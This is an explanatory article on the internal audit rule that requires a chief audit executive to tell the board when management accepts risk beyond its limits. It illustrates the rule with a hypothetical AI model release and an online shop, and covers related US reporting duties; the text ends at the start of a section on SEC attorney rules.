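# The internal auditor's duty to tell the board about unacceptable risk, applied to AI model releases

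## What is internal audit, and who normally decides which risks a company takes?

Internal audit is a team inside an organisation that checks how well the organisation governs itself, manages its risks and runs its safeguards. It reports to the board, and its head is usually called the chief audit executive. If senior managers accept a risk greater than the organisation is willing to bear and will not change course, the chief audit executive has a professional duty to tell the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, sets this rule, which was Standard 2600 until January 2025 and is now Standard 11.5.

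Suppose safety testers at an AI company find that users who word their requests in a certain way can get a new model to help them break into computer networks, and the engineers have no reliable fix. The chief executive and the other top executives, whom auditors call senior management, weigh the finding against the launch date and release the model anyway. The chief audit executive reads the test reports and thinks the risk is too high. Whether the auditor has a duty to tell the board depends on who had the right to make that decision and what limit the company had already set on such risks.

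### The board, the managers and the auditor

Under the newer definition in the IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024), "board" means the highest body that governs an organisation, usually a board of directors. The word also covers a committee with authority over internal audit. In most companies this is the audit committee, a few directors who oversee the accounts and the auditors. Where an organisation has no such body, "board" can mean whoever is at the top, even the head of the organisation and senior management. In that case, a duty to tell the board what the chief executive has done means very little.

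Below the board, most listed companies use the three lines model to divide the work of handling risk, according to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023). That article, by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, is the fullest case for bringing internal audit into AI companies. In the example company, the product team is the first line. It builds and runs the model and is accountable for its risks. The safety team belongs to the second line, with compliance and security specialists. It tests the model and advises and challenges the product team. Internal audit, the third line, examines how the safety team chose its tests, whether anyone softened the results as they were reported upward, and whether the safeguards that exist on paper also exist in the product. The auditors do not write filters or decide launch dates.

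These are roles more than departments. The IIA allows a single team to do both first-line and second-line work, and it warns against reading the numbers as a sequence, since all the lines work at the same time. Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms already used "three lines of defence", according to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary from the risk software maker Protecht. The IIA adopted the idea in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020. On 8 July 2026 it issued a new statement of the model that keeps the core structure.

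In discussions of AI, "internal audit" often means any check that a company makes on its own models. Schuett distinguishes this loose sense from the one used in corporate governance. An in-house group that tests a model for dangerous abilities is auditing in the loose sense. It is an internal audit function in the governance sense only if it stands outside management, reports to the board and examines the company's risk management. The safety team in the example therefore does not qualify just by being sceptical or good at its job.

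### Who accepts a risk

A company that has identified a risk has four usual responses. It can avoid the risk by dropping the activity, reduce it with safeguards, share it with someone else (typically an insurer), or accept it and carry on.

Suppose an online shop posts 10,000 parcels of glassware a year, each worth $40. In thin cardboard, 5% arrive broken, costing $20,000 in refunds. The manager could avoid the loss by no longer selling glassware, or share it by buying insurance. Padded boxes would cost $5,000 a year and cut breakages to 3%, or $12,000. Moulded foam would cost $18,000 a year and cut them to 1%, or $4,000. The residual risk is the breakage that remains with the safeguard in place, 3% with the boxes or 1% with the foam. The shop accepts that risk by continuing to post parcels, without anyone having to sign anything.

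The IIA defines risk appetite as the types and amount of risk that an organisation is willing to accept in pursuit of its strategies and objectives. The shop's board might be willing to lose some stock to sell fragile goods, but unwilling to see a customer cut. Risk tolerance is a narrower term for the limit on a particular risk or measure, often given as a number. The IIA added the term to its glossary only in 2024, and defines it as acceptable variations in performance related to achieving objectives.

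Suppose the shop's board has set the tolerance for breakages at 2%, because customers who receive broken goods do not come back. Boxes and refunds together would cost $17,000 a year, compared with $22,000 for foam and refunds, so the manager has a reasonable case for the boxes. But breakages with the boxes would be 3%, and only the board can raise the limit. The manager can ask it to, and it may well agree. A manager who buys the boxes without asking has accepted, on the company's behalf, a risk that the board had declined. If the board had set the limit at 4%, the same purchase would have been an ordinary business decision, and the auditor would have had no reason to object.

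Accepting risk, then, is part of management's job, and usually a legitimate part. In the IIA's scheme, the board sets the risk appetite, managers take risks within it, and auditors stay out of the choice. Protecht explains that under the 2026 statements, auditors may advise on how to respond to a risk but may not choose or carry out the response. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) likewise describes an auditor who gives assurance and advice but has no decision-making authority. An auditor who could veto the padded boxes would be doing management's job, and would then have to audit the results of that decision.

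Every AI model release involves accepting some risk in this way. Schuett points out that testers cannot feasibly check for every relevant capability, and developers discover some abilities long after release. Users also find ways around safeguards. A company that refused to release a model while any doubt remained would probably never release one. So an open safety finding does not by itself show that the executives in the example have overstepped. The auditor has to compare the residual risk with a limit, which the company may not have written down.

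For many AI companies, the closest thing to a written risk limit is a safety framework, a set of published rules on which safeguards a model's capabilities require before use or release. Schuett found that the 2023 and 2024 frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included commitments to pause development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate for the model's capabilities. He expected these commitments to be hard to apply because a pause is extremely costly and the people who judge the safeguards have strong incentives to find them adequate.

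The IIA defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and impact as an effect on the organisation's strategy or business objectives. Because these are the organisation's own objectives, harm to strangers counts only to the extent that the company aims to avoid it, the law requires the company to avoid it, or it would lead to lawsuits and lost customers. This matters more for AI than for glassware. The IIA also wants boards to align a company's activities with the interests of its stakeholders, who can include the public under its definition, but the board still decides how much weight those interests get.

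### Why one employee has a route past the chief executive

The board sets the limits, but it relies mostly on managers to tell it whether they are keeping to them. As Schuett observes, non-executive directors work only part-time, and the executives who brief them may tell them what they seem to want to hear. He describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which the board is responsible for overseeing the risk but knows less than the managers acting on its behalf. The directors of the glassware shop would find out about the 3% only if the manager put it in a report.

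Internal audit gives the directors a separate source of information. In Schuett's account, a chief risk officer, the executive in charge of risk management, reports to the board on how large the risks are, while the chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust those reports. In the AI example, executives might truthfully tell the directors that the model had passed its safety evaluation. The auditor could add that the evaluation had left out the requests that caused the trouble, or that the people who wanted the launch had also graded the results. Schuett considers this last problem a real danger because a model's developers often run its evaluations themselves.

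Schuett's cautionary example is the November 2023 crisis at OpenAI, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and board members then had to resign after criticism inside and outside the company. The directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information. Many details were not public when Schuett wrote, and he does not claim that an internal auditor would have changed the outcome. The episode supports the claim that such information gaps can have large consequences more than the claim that internal audit closes them.

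If the chief executive could fire the chief audit executive, the auditor would find it hard to take concerns to the board. The IIA therefore wants the board to hire and fire the chief audit executive, approve the audit plan and its resources, and meet with the auditor without managers present. The chief audit executive may still report to a senior manager for administrative purposes. The auditor must also stay out of management's decisions and decline to give assurance on any activity that internal audit runs or has recently run.

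The IIA doesn't object to a chief risk officer or chief compliance officer also reporting directly to the board, and the law requires it in some industries, especially finance. An AI company could give its head of safety the same access, and there are good reasons to. But the auditor's case for being heard is that they had no part in the decision, while the head of safety helps to shape the launch the directors would be asking about. The IIA regards second-line staff as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines.

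That claim can fail in practice. Schuett concedes that senior management can capture an internal audit function, that audits slow a company down, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can spot bad practice. The last condition is hard to meet when the practice is the testing of a frontier AI model. The board may not be very separate from management either. The IIA notes that in some jurisdictions the chief executive can sit on the board or even chair it.

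### Whom the IIA's standards bind

The IIA is a nonprofit association founded in 1941, and it is not a regulator. It has more than 265,000 members and has awarded more than 200,000 Certified Internal Auditor certificates, according to *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), an issue of Tone at the Top, the IIA's newsletter for directors and executives. The IIA published its rulebook, the Global Internal Audit Standards, on 9 January 2024. Auditors had to conform from 9 January 2025, according to the Chartered IIA, the British institute.

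On paper, the Standards apply to any individual or function that provides internal audit services, whether as employees or as outside contractors, according to the IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024), which matches the old rules to the new. The chief audit executive is accountable for the whole function's conformance. In the Standards, "must" marks an unconditional requirement, though the IIA recognises exceptional circumstances in which an auditor cannot meet one. The chief audit executive then has to find another way to achieve the rule's intent, document the deviation and explain it to the appropriate parties.

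In practice, however, the Standards have force where somebody has agreed to them or somebody with power expects them to be followed, because a private association cannot bind everyone just by declaring that its rules apply to them. Members of the IIA and holders of its certificate agree to the Standards personally. Many internal auditors may be neither, since, as Schuett notes, the job does not require the certificate. Companies adopt the Standards through the internal audit charter, a formal document that sets out the function's authority, position and reporting lines and goes to senior management and the board for approval.

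Regulators also give the IIA's Standards force, chiefly in finance, where supervisors in some countries expect internal auditors to follow them. Other supervisors require internal audit without requiring the Standards. The Central Bank of the UAE, for instance, tells banks to use the "three lines of defence" in managing operational risk, with internal audit providing independent assurance. A bank can do this without adopting the IIA's rule on telling the board about unacceptable risk.

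Elsewhere a company may have no internal audit function. The IIA's *Statements of Position* page calls internal audit a leading practice but acknowledges that not every organisation has to have it. Where there is no chief audit executive, nobody has the duty to go to the board. Schuett looked at public information on the leading AI developers, and they did not seem to have set up internal audit functions.

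## What does the rule require, and what did the 2024 rewrite change?

If a company has a chief audit executive who works under the Standards, the four binding sentences of Standard 11.5, "Communicating the Acceptance of Risks", set out that executive's duty to go to the board. *Lesson 13*, part of a course by Illinois's State Internal Audit Advisory Board (SIAAB), reprints them along with the IIA's guidance.

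Under the rule, the chief audit executive "must communicate unacceptable levels of risk". The executive must discuss the matter with senior management after concluding that management has accepted more risk than the organisation's risk appetite or risk tolerance allows. If the executive determines that senior management has not resolved the matter, it must go to the board. Resolving the risk is "not the responsibility of the chief audit executive".

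### Who judges, and what they judge

The chief audit executive decides whether management has accepted the risk, whether the risk is above the limit, and whether the discussion with senior management has settled the matter. Senior management does not have to agree on any of these points. If it says the problem is solved and the chief audit executive disagrees, the chief audit executive must still tell the board.

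Managers can accept a risk by letting a deadline pass. If the engineers at the AI company promise to fix the fault in the model by March and have done nothing by June, a companion rule, Standard 15.2, requires the auditors to get an explanation from management and document it. The chief audit executive then determines whether senior management has accepted the risk "by delay or inaction", as the IIA puts it. Standard 15.2 mentions only risk tolerance, while Standard 11.5 also mentions risk appetite.

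The auditor must tell senior management and then the board. The four sentences do not mention regulators, customers or the public, and they leave the remedy to others. The auditor does not have to persuade the directors, and the guidance says that the board decides how to take the concern up with management.

### From "resolution" to "communicating"

The rule's basic form dates from the early 2000s, but its old title emphasized settling the disagreement. The IIA's *Professional Practices Framework*, probably from the first half of that decade, lists Standard 2600 as "Resolution of Management's Acceptance of Risks". The Standards were changing often at the time. One set of amendments, published in December 2003, took effect on 1 January 2004 (IIA, 2003).

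In the wording of those years, the rule applied when the chief audit executive believed that senior management had accepted a residual risk that was unacceptable to the organisation. The auditor "should" discuss the risk with senior management and, if that failed, "should" report it to the board for resolution.

In the edition that the IIA (2008) issued on 1 October, the first standard, on the audit charter, already used "must", and Standard 2600 probably switched from "should" to "must" at about the same time. This made the rule stricter, because "should", as the IIA later defined it, allowed an auditor to depart from a rule when the circumstances justified it. At some point the title of Standard 2600 also became "Resolution of Senior Management's Acceptance of Risks". SIAAB's *IIA Performance Standards 2500 and 2600* still uses that title in its heading, above the 2017 text that had replaced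 it.

The last wording of Standard 2600, usually cited as the 2017 text, dates from 2013 or earlier. British public bodies adopted it on 1 April 2013 as part of the *Public Sector Internal Audit Standards*, published by the Chartered Institute of Public Finance and Accountancy (CIPFA) with other standard setters. That document copies the IIA's mandatory text and adds British notes in places, but none to Standard 2600. Its version of the standard matches the 2017 text word for word apart from the spelling of "organisation".

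By 2013 the title was "Communicating the Acceptance of Risks", which describes what the auditor does but not what the board does. The auditor now had to "conclude" rather than "believe". The phrase "for resolution" was gone, and under an attached interpretation the auditor was not responsible for resolving the risk. The rule now covered risks that "may be unacceptable to the organization", not only those that were unacceptable.

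### What the 2024 text changed

The last wording of Standard 2600 and the text of Standard 11.5 compare as follows.

| | Standard 2600 (2017 edition) | Standard 11.5 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statement | None | The chief audit executive "must communicate unacceptable levels of risk" |
| Level of risk | "may be unacceptable to the organization" | "exceeds the organization's risk appetite or risk tolerance" |
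| First step | Discuss with senior management | Discuss with senior management |
| Second step | "must communicate the matter to the board" | "must be escalated to the board" |
| Resolving the risk | Not the auditor's job, according to the interpretation | Not the auditor's job, according to the requirement itself |
| How the auditor learns of the risk | Audits, follow-up work "or other means", in the interpretation | Similar list, in non-binding guidance |

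Most of these changes matter less than they seem to. The sentence about not resolving the risk has moved from the interpretation into the main requirement, but it was already binding because interpretations were mandatory under the 2017 Standards. The change from "communicate" to "escalated" also matters less than it seems to. The IIA's *Implementation Guide Standard 2600*, written for the 2017 edition, already told auditors to "escalate" a concern from line managers to senior management, and the IIA's mapping of old rules to new treats the two sentences about the board as counterparts. The new sentence does not name who goes to the board, but the guidance makes clear that it is the chief audit executive.

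The IIA does not seem to have thought it was creating a new duty. Its *Conformance Readiness Assessment* (2024) goes through the new requirements one by one, and under communication it lists Standards 11.1 and 11.3 but not 11.5. Elsewhere it does list new reasons for going to the board. For instance, the chief audit executive must now go to the board if management restricts the scope of an audit and will not give way.

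### Did the threshold rise?

Only the change in the level of risk could make a difference in practice. The old text required the auditor to be sure that management had accepted the risk, but not that the organisation would find it unacceptable. The new text requires a conclusion on both.

Suppose the glassware shop starts storing customers' card details on its own server. The board has never discussed data theft, and the auditor thinks the directors are about as likely as not to object. The old wording required the auditor to raise the matter with senior management and, if it stayed unresolved, with the board. Under the new wording, an auditor who cannot conclude that the risk exceeds the limit has no duty to do either. That is a loss, because the directors set the limit and are best able to clear up the doubt.

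The IIA's *Implementation Guide 2060* shows that a second rule in the 2017 edition also used "may be." It required the chief audit executive's regular reports to senior management and the board to cover management's response to any risk that, in the auditor's judgment, might be unacceptable. The directors could therefore learn of a doubtful case without a formal dispute.

There are three reasons to think that the threshold moved less than this suggests. First, the IIA's guidance on the old rule was already strict, applying Standard 2600 to "highly significant risks" that the chief audit executive judged to be beyond the organisation's tolerance. An auditor who followed it would probably not have gone to the board on even odds about the card details. However, the guidance was only advice, and the binding text was broader.

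Second, the new rule does not require a written limit. Under the guidance, the chief audit executive should learn what the organisation considers acceptable through discussions with the board and senior management, contacts with other stakeholders, and audit work. In the guidance, the auditor's "professional judgment contributes to the determination" that a risk is over the limit.

The drafting history also supports this. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2023), the draft for public comment, made risk tolerance the only trigger, and its guidance on documenting such cases referred to the organisation's "stated risk tolerance". The final version added risk appetite, a broader and vaguer term, and dropped "stated". The draft would have given an auditor at a company with no numerical limit weak grounds for invoking the rule, and the final version gives better ones.

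Third, other duties cover some of the doubtful cases. Standard 1.1 requires internal auditors to disclose all material facts they know of that could affect the organisation's ability to make well-informed decisions. The older code of ethics, as CIPFA printed it, covered only facts whose omission might distort the reporting of the activities under review. An auditor who is unsure about the card details may still have to tell the organisation what they know, although Standard 1.1 does not say they must tell the board.

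The new text can require auditors to report small breaches of a clear limit that the 2017 guide did not. With the manager's padded boxes, the shop's breakage rate is one percentage point above the board's limit, which means 100 extra broken parcels and $4,000 more in refunds a year. Nobody would call that a highly significant risk, so under the 2017 guide the auditor would not have had to tell the board. Under Standard 11.5, the risk exceeds the tolerance, so the auditor must tell the board if neither the manager nor senior management will reduce the risk or ask the board to raise the limit. In practice, someone would probably settle the matter long before then.

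So the rewrite made little difference to the gravest risks, which any sensible board would refuse. It weakened the duty where the auditor is honestly unsure where the limit lies and strengthened it where the board has set a numerical limit. A later section discusses how far an AI company's published safety rules count as such a limit.

### What the public said about the draft

The published record of the IIA's consultation on the draft contains almost nothing about Standard 11.5. According to the IIA's *Report on the Standard-setting and Public Comment Processes* (2024), a survey that ran from 1 March to 26 June 2023 drew 1,612 completed responses with almost 19,000 comments, and more than 60 people and organisations sent letters. The IIA sorted the comments into 12 major themes and 36 additional ones, none of which concerns Standard 11.5. For the part of the Standards that contains it, 78%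 of respondents agreed with the draft and 10% disagreed.

Some respondents may well have commented on the rule, since the IIA reported only the points it considered common or important. But two European bodies with an obvious interest in the subject did not mention it in their letters either. FERMA (2023), the federation of European risk managers' associations, discussed the definition of risk appetite and wanted it to refer to the pursuit of "value" instead of "business objectives". The IIA dropped "business" but kept "objectives". Accountancy Europe's *Proposed Global Internal Audit Standards* (2023), a letter from a federation of 50 accountancy bodies, was mostly about the role of internal audit in governance and the length of the document.

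Among the published themes, the closest to the rule is a complaint about Standard 13.2, on assessing risk before an audit. Commenters objected that risk tolerance "often is not objectively known". The IIA responded by requiring auditors to understand the organisation's risk tolerance only "if established". It did not add that qualification to Standard 11.5, where the same difficulty arises with more at stake. One reading is that an organisation with no established tolerance still has a risk appetite, so the auditor always has something to measure against. The IIA's report does not say whether it added the word "appetite" for that reason.

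The IIA's standards board also decided that the final version did not need another consultation, partly because it was no more stringent than the draft. The board evidently saw the addition of risk appetite as a clarification.

### What binds and what only advises

In the 2024 Standards, the IIA separates each rule into requirements, considerations for implementation, and examples of evidence. The IIA's *What updates have been made to reporting and communication standards?* (2024) confirms that only the requirements are mandatory. The mandatory part of Standard 11.5 is its four sentences of requirements. The other two parts use "should" for practices the IIA prefers and "may" for options.

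The guidance still adds detail to the rule. It says the chief audit executive "should" understand management's policies for accepting risk, and should talk to the managers responsible for the area before going higher. The audit team's procedures should provide for recording the risk, the reason for concern, management's reason for not acting, the name of the person who accepted the risk, and the date of the discussion. The name matters because it is hard to put a risk before a board when people tolerated it but no one in particular accepted it. Leaving out the name departs from good practice but doesn't break the rule.

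The chief audit executive "may" discuss with the board how to document and communicate risks above the limit, and seek its agreement. The IIA left this optional, though it could reasonably have required it. An agreement could settle how quickly the auditor has to report, in what order people hear of the problem, and when to consult the company's lawyers. Without one, the auditor has to work these things out during a dispute.

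People tend to start treating options like this one as expectations. Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, lists agreeing an approach with the board among the tasks of chief audit executives under Standard 11.5, without indicating that it is voluntary. Respondents to the 2023 consultation worried that regulators and the outside assessors who review audit teams would treat the guidance as a checklist. Accountancy Europe asked for a clearer line between mandatory, conditional and optional material. The IIA moved some detail out of the requirements and renamed the last part of each standard "Examples of Evidence of Conformance" to stress that the items were only examples.

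One line of the guidance seems to narrow the rule by applying the requirements only when the chief audit executive cannot reach agreement with the managers responsible for the risk. The binding text has no such exception. The two are consistent if agreement means that the managers will bring the risk back under the limit, because they are then no longer accepting it. If they agree only to monitor the risk, they are still accepting it, and an auditor who settled for that would be relying on guidance against the plain words of the requirement.

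### Harm to people

The list of harms in the 2017 guide covered risks to the organisation's reputation, risks that "could harm people", heavy fines and other penalties, material misstatements, fraud or other illegal acts, and serious obstacles to strategic objectives. The 2024 list is nearly the same, but it adds conflicts of interest and changes the second item to "Harm to the organization's employees or other stakeholders".

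The old list covered any person, including someone injured by a company's product who was neither its employee nor its customer. Under the new list, that person has to be a stakeholder, which the 2023 draft defined as a party with a direct or indirect interest in the organisation's activities and outcomes. The draft gave employees, customers, suppliers, shareholders, regulators and banks as examples, and added that the public "may also be a stakeholder". An auditor can read that definition broadly enough to include almost anyone, or narrowly enough to exclude a stranger whose network a criminal breaks into with the help of an AI model. The narrower wording was already in the draft, so it did not come from the consultation.

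The list's purpose has also changed. In the 2017 guide, it gave examples of the highly significant risks the standard covered, so an auditor could cite the line about harming people as a reason for raising a concern. In the 2023 draft, it gave examples of risks that might exceed the organisation's tolerance. The final text introduces it as a list of impacts that may follow when risks exceed the risk appetite. An auditor who reads it that way gets less help in deciding whether a risk has exceeded that limit.

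Neither list was binding, and neither made harm to people a reason to escalate by itself. Under the 2017 guide, the auditor still had to judge that the risk was beyond the organisation's tolerance, and under Standard 11.5 the risk has to exceed its appetite or tolerance. If a company's board has knowingly accepted a risk to outsiders, the four sentences don't require the auditor to escalate it, however serious the injuries might be.

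## What steps must the auditor take, and where does the duty end?

Before taking a matter to the board under Standard 11.5, the chief audit executive normally discusses it with the managers responsible for the risk and with senior management. The matter can stall at either step.

Suppose the glassware shop's directors have now discussed data theft and ruled that customers' card details must never be stored unencrypted on the shop's server. In February, the auditors find 6,000 unencrypted records there. The website manager agrees to encrypt them by 30 April.

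### How the auditor finds out

The simplest case is an audit finding that a manager openly rejects. IIA Standard 14.4 requires auditors who disagree with a manager about a fix to follow a set procedure in which both sides give their reasons. The auditor should therefore know why the manager refused.

A chief audit executive can also hear of a risk from colleagues on the audit team, the company's risk management process or ordinary conversation with managers. The IIA's 2017 guide expected chief audit executives to maintain a network of such contacts and follow industry trends. The University of New England's *Communicating the Acceptance of Risks* (2019), an Australian rulebook, makes every auditor on the staff responsible for telling the chief audit executive about any risk they believe is unacceptable.

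The process may never start. If the audit plan leaves out the web server, the auditors depend on what managers choose to mention. The duty starts only when the chief audit executive "concludes" that management has accepted too much risk, and one who keeps asking for more evidence may never reach a conclusion.

### When delay counts as acceptance

Managers can agree to a fix and then not do it, so Standard 15.2 requires auditors to ask about progress, run follow-up checks in proportion to the risk, and record the status of each fix in a tracking system. In mid-May, the shop's system shows that the encryption is two weeks late. The auditors ask for an explanation, as the standard requires, and the manager says it would be better to wait until after Christmas.

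The explanation matters because some delays are innocent. If the supplier had sent faulty software and the manager had moved the records offline in the meantime, nobody would have accepted the risk. Waiting for Christmas, however, is a choice to live with the risk for another seven months. The IIA sets no number of days after which a late fix becomes an accepted risk. Its guidance says only that the chief audit executive "may conclude" from insufficient progress that a risk has been accepted.

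The IIA's *Combined PAs* (2009), a collection of non-binding practice advisories, tells auditors to plan their follow-up according to the importance of the finding, the effort and cost of the fix, its complexity, the time involved and the damage if the fix fails. These factors can also help auditors tell a slow fix from an abandoned one. For example, a three-month delay is hard to justify when the weakness is serious and the fix is cheap and simple.

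Extensions are harder to handle. The current guidance encourages the auditor to agree an updated plan with the manager, and Standard 15.2 doesn't limit how often they can do so. A manager who moves the date from April to June, then to September, then to January always has an up-to-date plan, while the records stay unencrypted. An auditor who looks only at the tracking system would see nothing wrong. By the second or third extension, the sensible conclusion is that management has accepted the risk by delaying, even if the plan is up to date.

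A manager can also report a fix as complete when it isn't. The guidance allows auditors to choose which completed fixes to check based on risk, so a false report on a minor finding might go undetected for years.

### From the managers to the board

The auditor first talks to the managers responsible for the risk. The auditor presents the finding and the limit, and the managers explain why they have not acted. They may show that the auditor has misunderstood the facts, for instance because most of the records are dummy data for testing. If they agree to a fix that brings the risk back within the limit, the matter ends there. This conversation is recommended but not required, so an auditor can skip it in an emergency.

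The auditor must then speak to senior management, bringing the managers' reasons as well as the finding. The executives can order the fix, ask the board to change the limit, or back the managers. The IIA's 2017 guide let the auditor choose the setting, such as a private talk with one executive or a meeting with specialists from several departments. Specialists can correct factual mistakes, but an executive may find it harder to back down in front of them.

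Suppose the shop's chief executive backs the website manager on 10 June because encryption would cost $15,000 and slow the checkout in the busiest season. Those may be good reasons to ask the directors to change their rule, but not to ignore it. An executive can also stall by asking for further analysis or never replying. The auditor can take the next step without an outright refusal, because that step depends only on whether senior management has resolved the matter. The chief audit executive must decide when the executives have had long enough.

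The directors could then order the encryption, stop the shop storing card details, or let the records stay as they are until January. Standard 8.1 expects the board to have already agreed with the chief audit executive which issues should come to it, and how. The IIA calls such expectations "essential conditions" but cannot impose them on directors. If a board declines to meet them, the chief audit executive has to explain how that could weaken internal audit.

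Timing is the main obstacle at this stage. Boards typically hold formal meetings about once a quarter. If the shop's next meeting is on 9 September, an auditor who waits for it will reach the board 13 weeks after the chief executive's answer. The guidance notes that auditors and directors often speak between meetings, so the auditor would do better to phone the chair of the audit committee on 11 June.

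### The written record

For the shop, the written record that the guidance recommends might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| The risk | Card details of 6,000 customers sit unencrypted on the web server |
| Reason for concern | The board has ruled this out, and a thief could use the details at once |
| Management's reason for not acting | Encryption costs $15,000 and would slow the checkout before Christmas |
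| Person who accepted the risk | The chief executive, by name |
| Date of the discussion | 10 June |

Management's reason deserves as much care as the others, since the directors may find it convincing. The guidance to Standard 8.1 advises auditors to discuss disagreements with senior management first, so that the board gets an accurate account that includes management's side. The IIA's 2017 guide suggested a memo to file for one-to-one conversations and private sessions, which may leave no minutes. The memo also protects the auditor, who may later have to prove who knew what and when. The Wells Fargo case in the next section raises the same question.

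The 2017 guide advised consulting the company's general counsel about, for example, a possible breach of law or regulation, and the current guidance suggests that a company's procedures may require this. One reason is legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. The IIA's 2009 advisories warned that other parties may obtain unprotected audit records in legal proceedings. After a data theft, a memo that names the executive who accepted the risk could be strong evidence against the company.

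Counsel may therefore want less in writing when the auditor needs a fuller record. Standard 11.5 does not require a lawyer's consent for escalation, and the general counsel's client is the company, not the auditor or the chief executive. An auditor can take advice on wording the memo or marking it as privileged, but following advice not to tell the board at all would breach the standard.

### When the chief executive has accepted the risk

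The shop's case is awkward because the chief executive is the most senior manager the auditor can go to before the board. The IIA considers it leading practice for the chief audit executive to report administratively to the chief executive, so the auditor may have to raise a complaint with the boss it concerns. The rule has no exception for cases where talking to senior management would be useless. It also doesn't specify which senior managers the auditor has to talk to, so a conversation with the finance director would arguably satisfy it. Hiding the matter from the chief executive would still usually be a poor idea, because the directors will want to hear the chief executive's account.

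Private sessions with the board matter most here. The guidance says the board and the chief audit executive should meet without management at least once a year, and it calls quarterly meetings a leading practice. If these sessions are routine, an auditor can raise the chief executive's decision without requesting a special meeting that would alert everyone. The auditor should normally tell senior management about these discussions, unless that would be inappropriate, for example when they concern an executive's impropriety.

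Practitioners differ in emphasis. In the IIA's *Elevating Internal Audit Communication With the Board* (March 2026), Sarah Francis of the accounting firm EY argues that without such access the board may not get unfiltered information. Fábio Pimpão, head of internal audit at the appliance maker Whirlpool, wants top executives to know in advance what the audit committee will hear. He says bringing the committee a major concern without a plan agreed with others "puts everyone in a bad situation". That is sound advice for most findings, but when the concern is an executive's refusal to agree to a plan, an auditor who waited for agreement would never get to the board.

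Even a private session may not be enough if the chief executive chairs the board. The guidance to Standard 1.2 says the auditor should take concerns about ethical misconduct by the chair to the whole board. There is no similar advice for a chair who has only accepted too much risk, though doing the same seems reasonable.

### What the rule lacks

Standard 11.5 sets no deadline. Standard 11.2 calls for methods that promote "timely" communication, and under its guidance what counts as timely may vary between organisations. Organisations can add a time limit when they adopt the rule, but the University of New England's protocol, which otherwise closely repeats Standard 2600, has none.

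The auditor also cannot stop the activity. The shop goes on taking card details while the auditor talks to the manager, the chief executive and the directors. A month's delay would matter little for a weakness that has existed for years without any thief noticing it. But if a company does something it cannot take back, the directors might hear about the risk only after the harm is done.

Finally, the rule does not provide for reports outside the organisation. Its opening sentence names no audience, but the rest of the text and the confidentiality rules make it hard to interpret that sentence as allowing for external reports.

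### Going outside the organisation

Under Standard 5.2, internal auditors must not disclose confidential information to unauthorised parties "unless there is a legal or professional responsibility to do so". Standard 5.1 bars them from using information for personal gain or against the organisation's "legitimate and ethical objectives". Unless the law provides otherwise, Standard 11.3 requires chief audit executives to seek advice from legal counsel or senior management, where such advice is required, before releasing a final audit report to outsiders. The older rule on audit records, which the IIA reprinted in 2009, was stricter because it required the approval of senior management or counsel, as appropriate, before any outsider saw them.

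The duty to report can extend outside the organisation when conduct is illegal. Standard 1.3 requires internal auditors who identify legal or regulatory violations to report them to people or bodies with the authority to act, as laws, regulations and the organisation's policies specify. If a data protection law obliges the shop to tell a regulator about its unencrypted records, the auditors cannot use confidentiality as a reason to stay silent. If the law names nobody outside the shop, Standard 1.3 does not add an outside recipient. The requirement also does not cover a risk that is far above the board's limit but breaks no law.

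The profession's older guidance, in Practice Advisory 2440-2, described taking sensitive information outside the chain of command as the auditor's own professional decision. The Chartered IIA's *Internal audit and whistleblowing* quotes the advisory's test, under which the auditor should have good grounds for believing that "substantial, credible evidence" supports the claim of wrongdoing, and that the law, a regulator's rules, or a professional or ethical obligation calls for going further.

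A later version of the Chartered IIA's position keeps this test almost word for word and adds references to British and Irish laws that protect some people who report wrongdoing. The institute treats a report to senior management or the board as normal audit work, not whistleblowing. It regards disclosure to the media as a last resort.

The test fits fraud better than it fits accepted risk because it concerns wrongdoing. The institute's examples include illegal activity, abuse of power and misconduct that endangers public health or safety. An executive who takes a lawful but reckless risk may have done none of these. An auditor who reported that risk to a regulator would have to rely on the "ethical obligation" part of the test, would have little evidence that a duty existed, and might breach Standard 5.2. A later section covers some other outside routes for staff at AI companies.

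### The external auditor's duty under Section 10A

Under American law, some auditors' reports can go beyond the board. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act (U.S. Code *§ 78j–1*), which Congress added in 1995, applies to the accounting firms that audit the financial statements of companies reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. It covers illegal acts, meaning breaches of any law or any regulation with the force of law.

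The firm's duty begins when it comes across information suggesting that an illegal act may have occurred, even one too small to affect the accounts. It must determine whether the act is likely to have happened and how it could affect the financial statements, including through fines and damages. It must then inform management as soon as practicable and make sure the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.

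The firm has a second duty, to report directly to the full board, if it concludes that (1) the illegal act has a material effect on the financial statements, (2) senior management has not taken timely and appropriate action and the board has not made it do so, and (3) this failure can reasonably be expected to justify the firm's resignation or a departure from its standard audit report.

If the board receives the report on a Monday, the company has until the end of Tuesday to notify the SEC and give the firm a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the firm must resign or send its own report to the SEC by the end of Wednesday. A firm that resigns must still send the report by the same deadline.

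Congress allowed the SEC to fine a firm that wilfully fails to report, along with anyone else who caused the failure. It also barred private lawsuits against the firm over what it wrote in a report that the section requires it to send to the SEC.

Section 10A is therefore much stronger than Standard 11.5 where it applies, but it covers much less. The shop's unencrypted records might break a data protection law, and an external auditor who learned of this would have to tell management and the audit committee. The SEC would hear of it only if the likely fines were large enough to matter to the accounts. A danger to customers that broke no law would not trigger the section. The shop's internal auditors could not use it either. The section also bars the external audit firm from doing the same client's internal audit work.

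### The lawyer's duty under Part 205

The SEC also regulates the in-house and outside lawyers who represent such companies before it. Its rule, *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003), is usually called Part 205. Congress required the rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which it passed after a series of accounting scandals.

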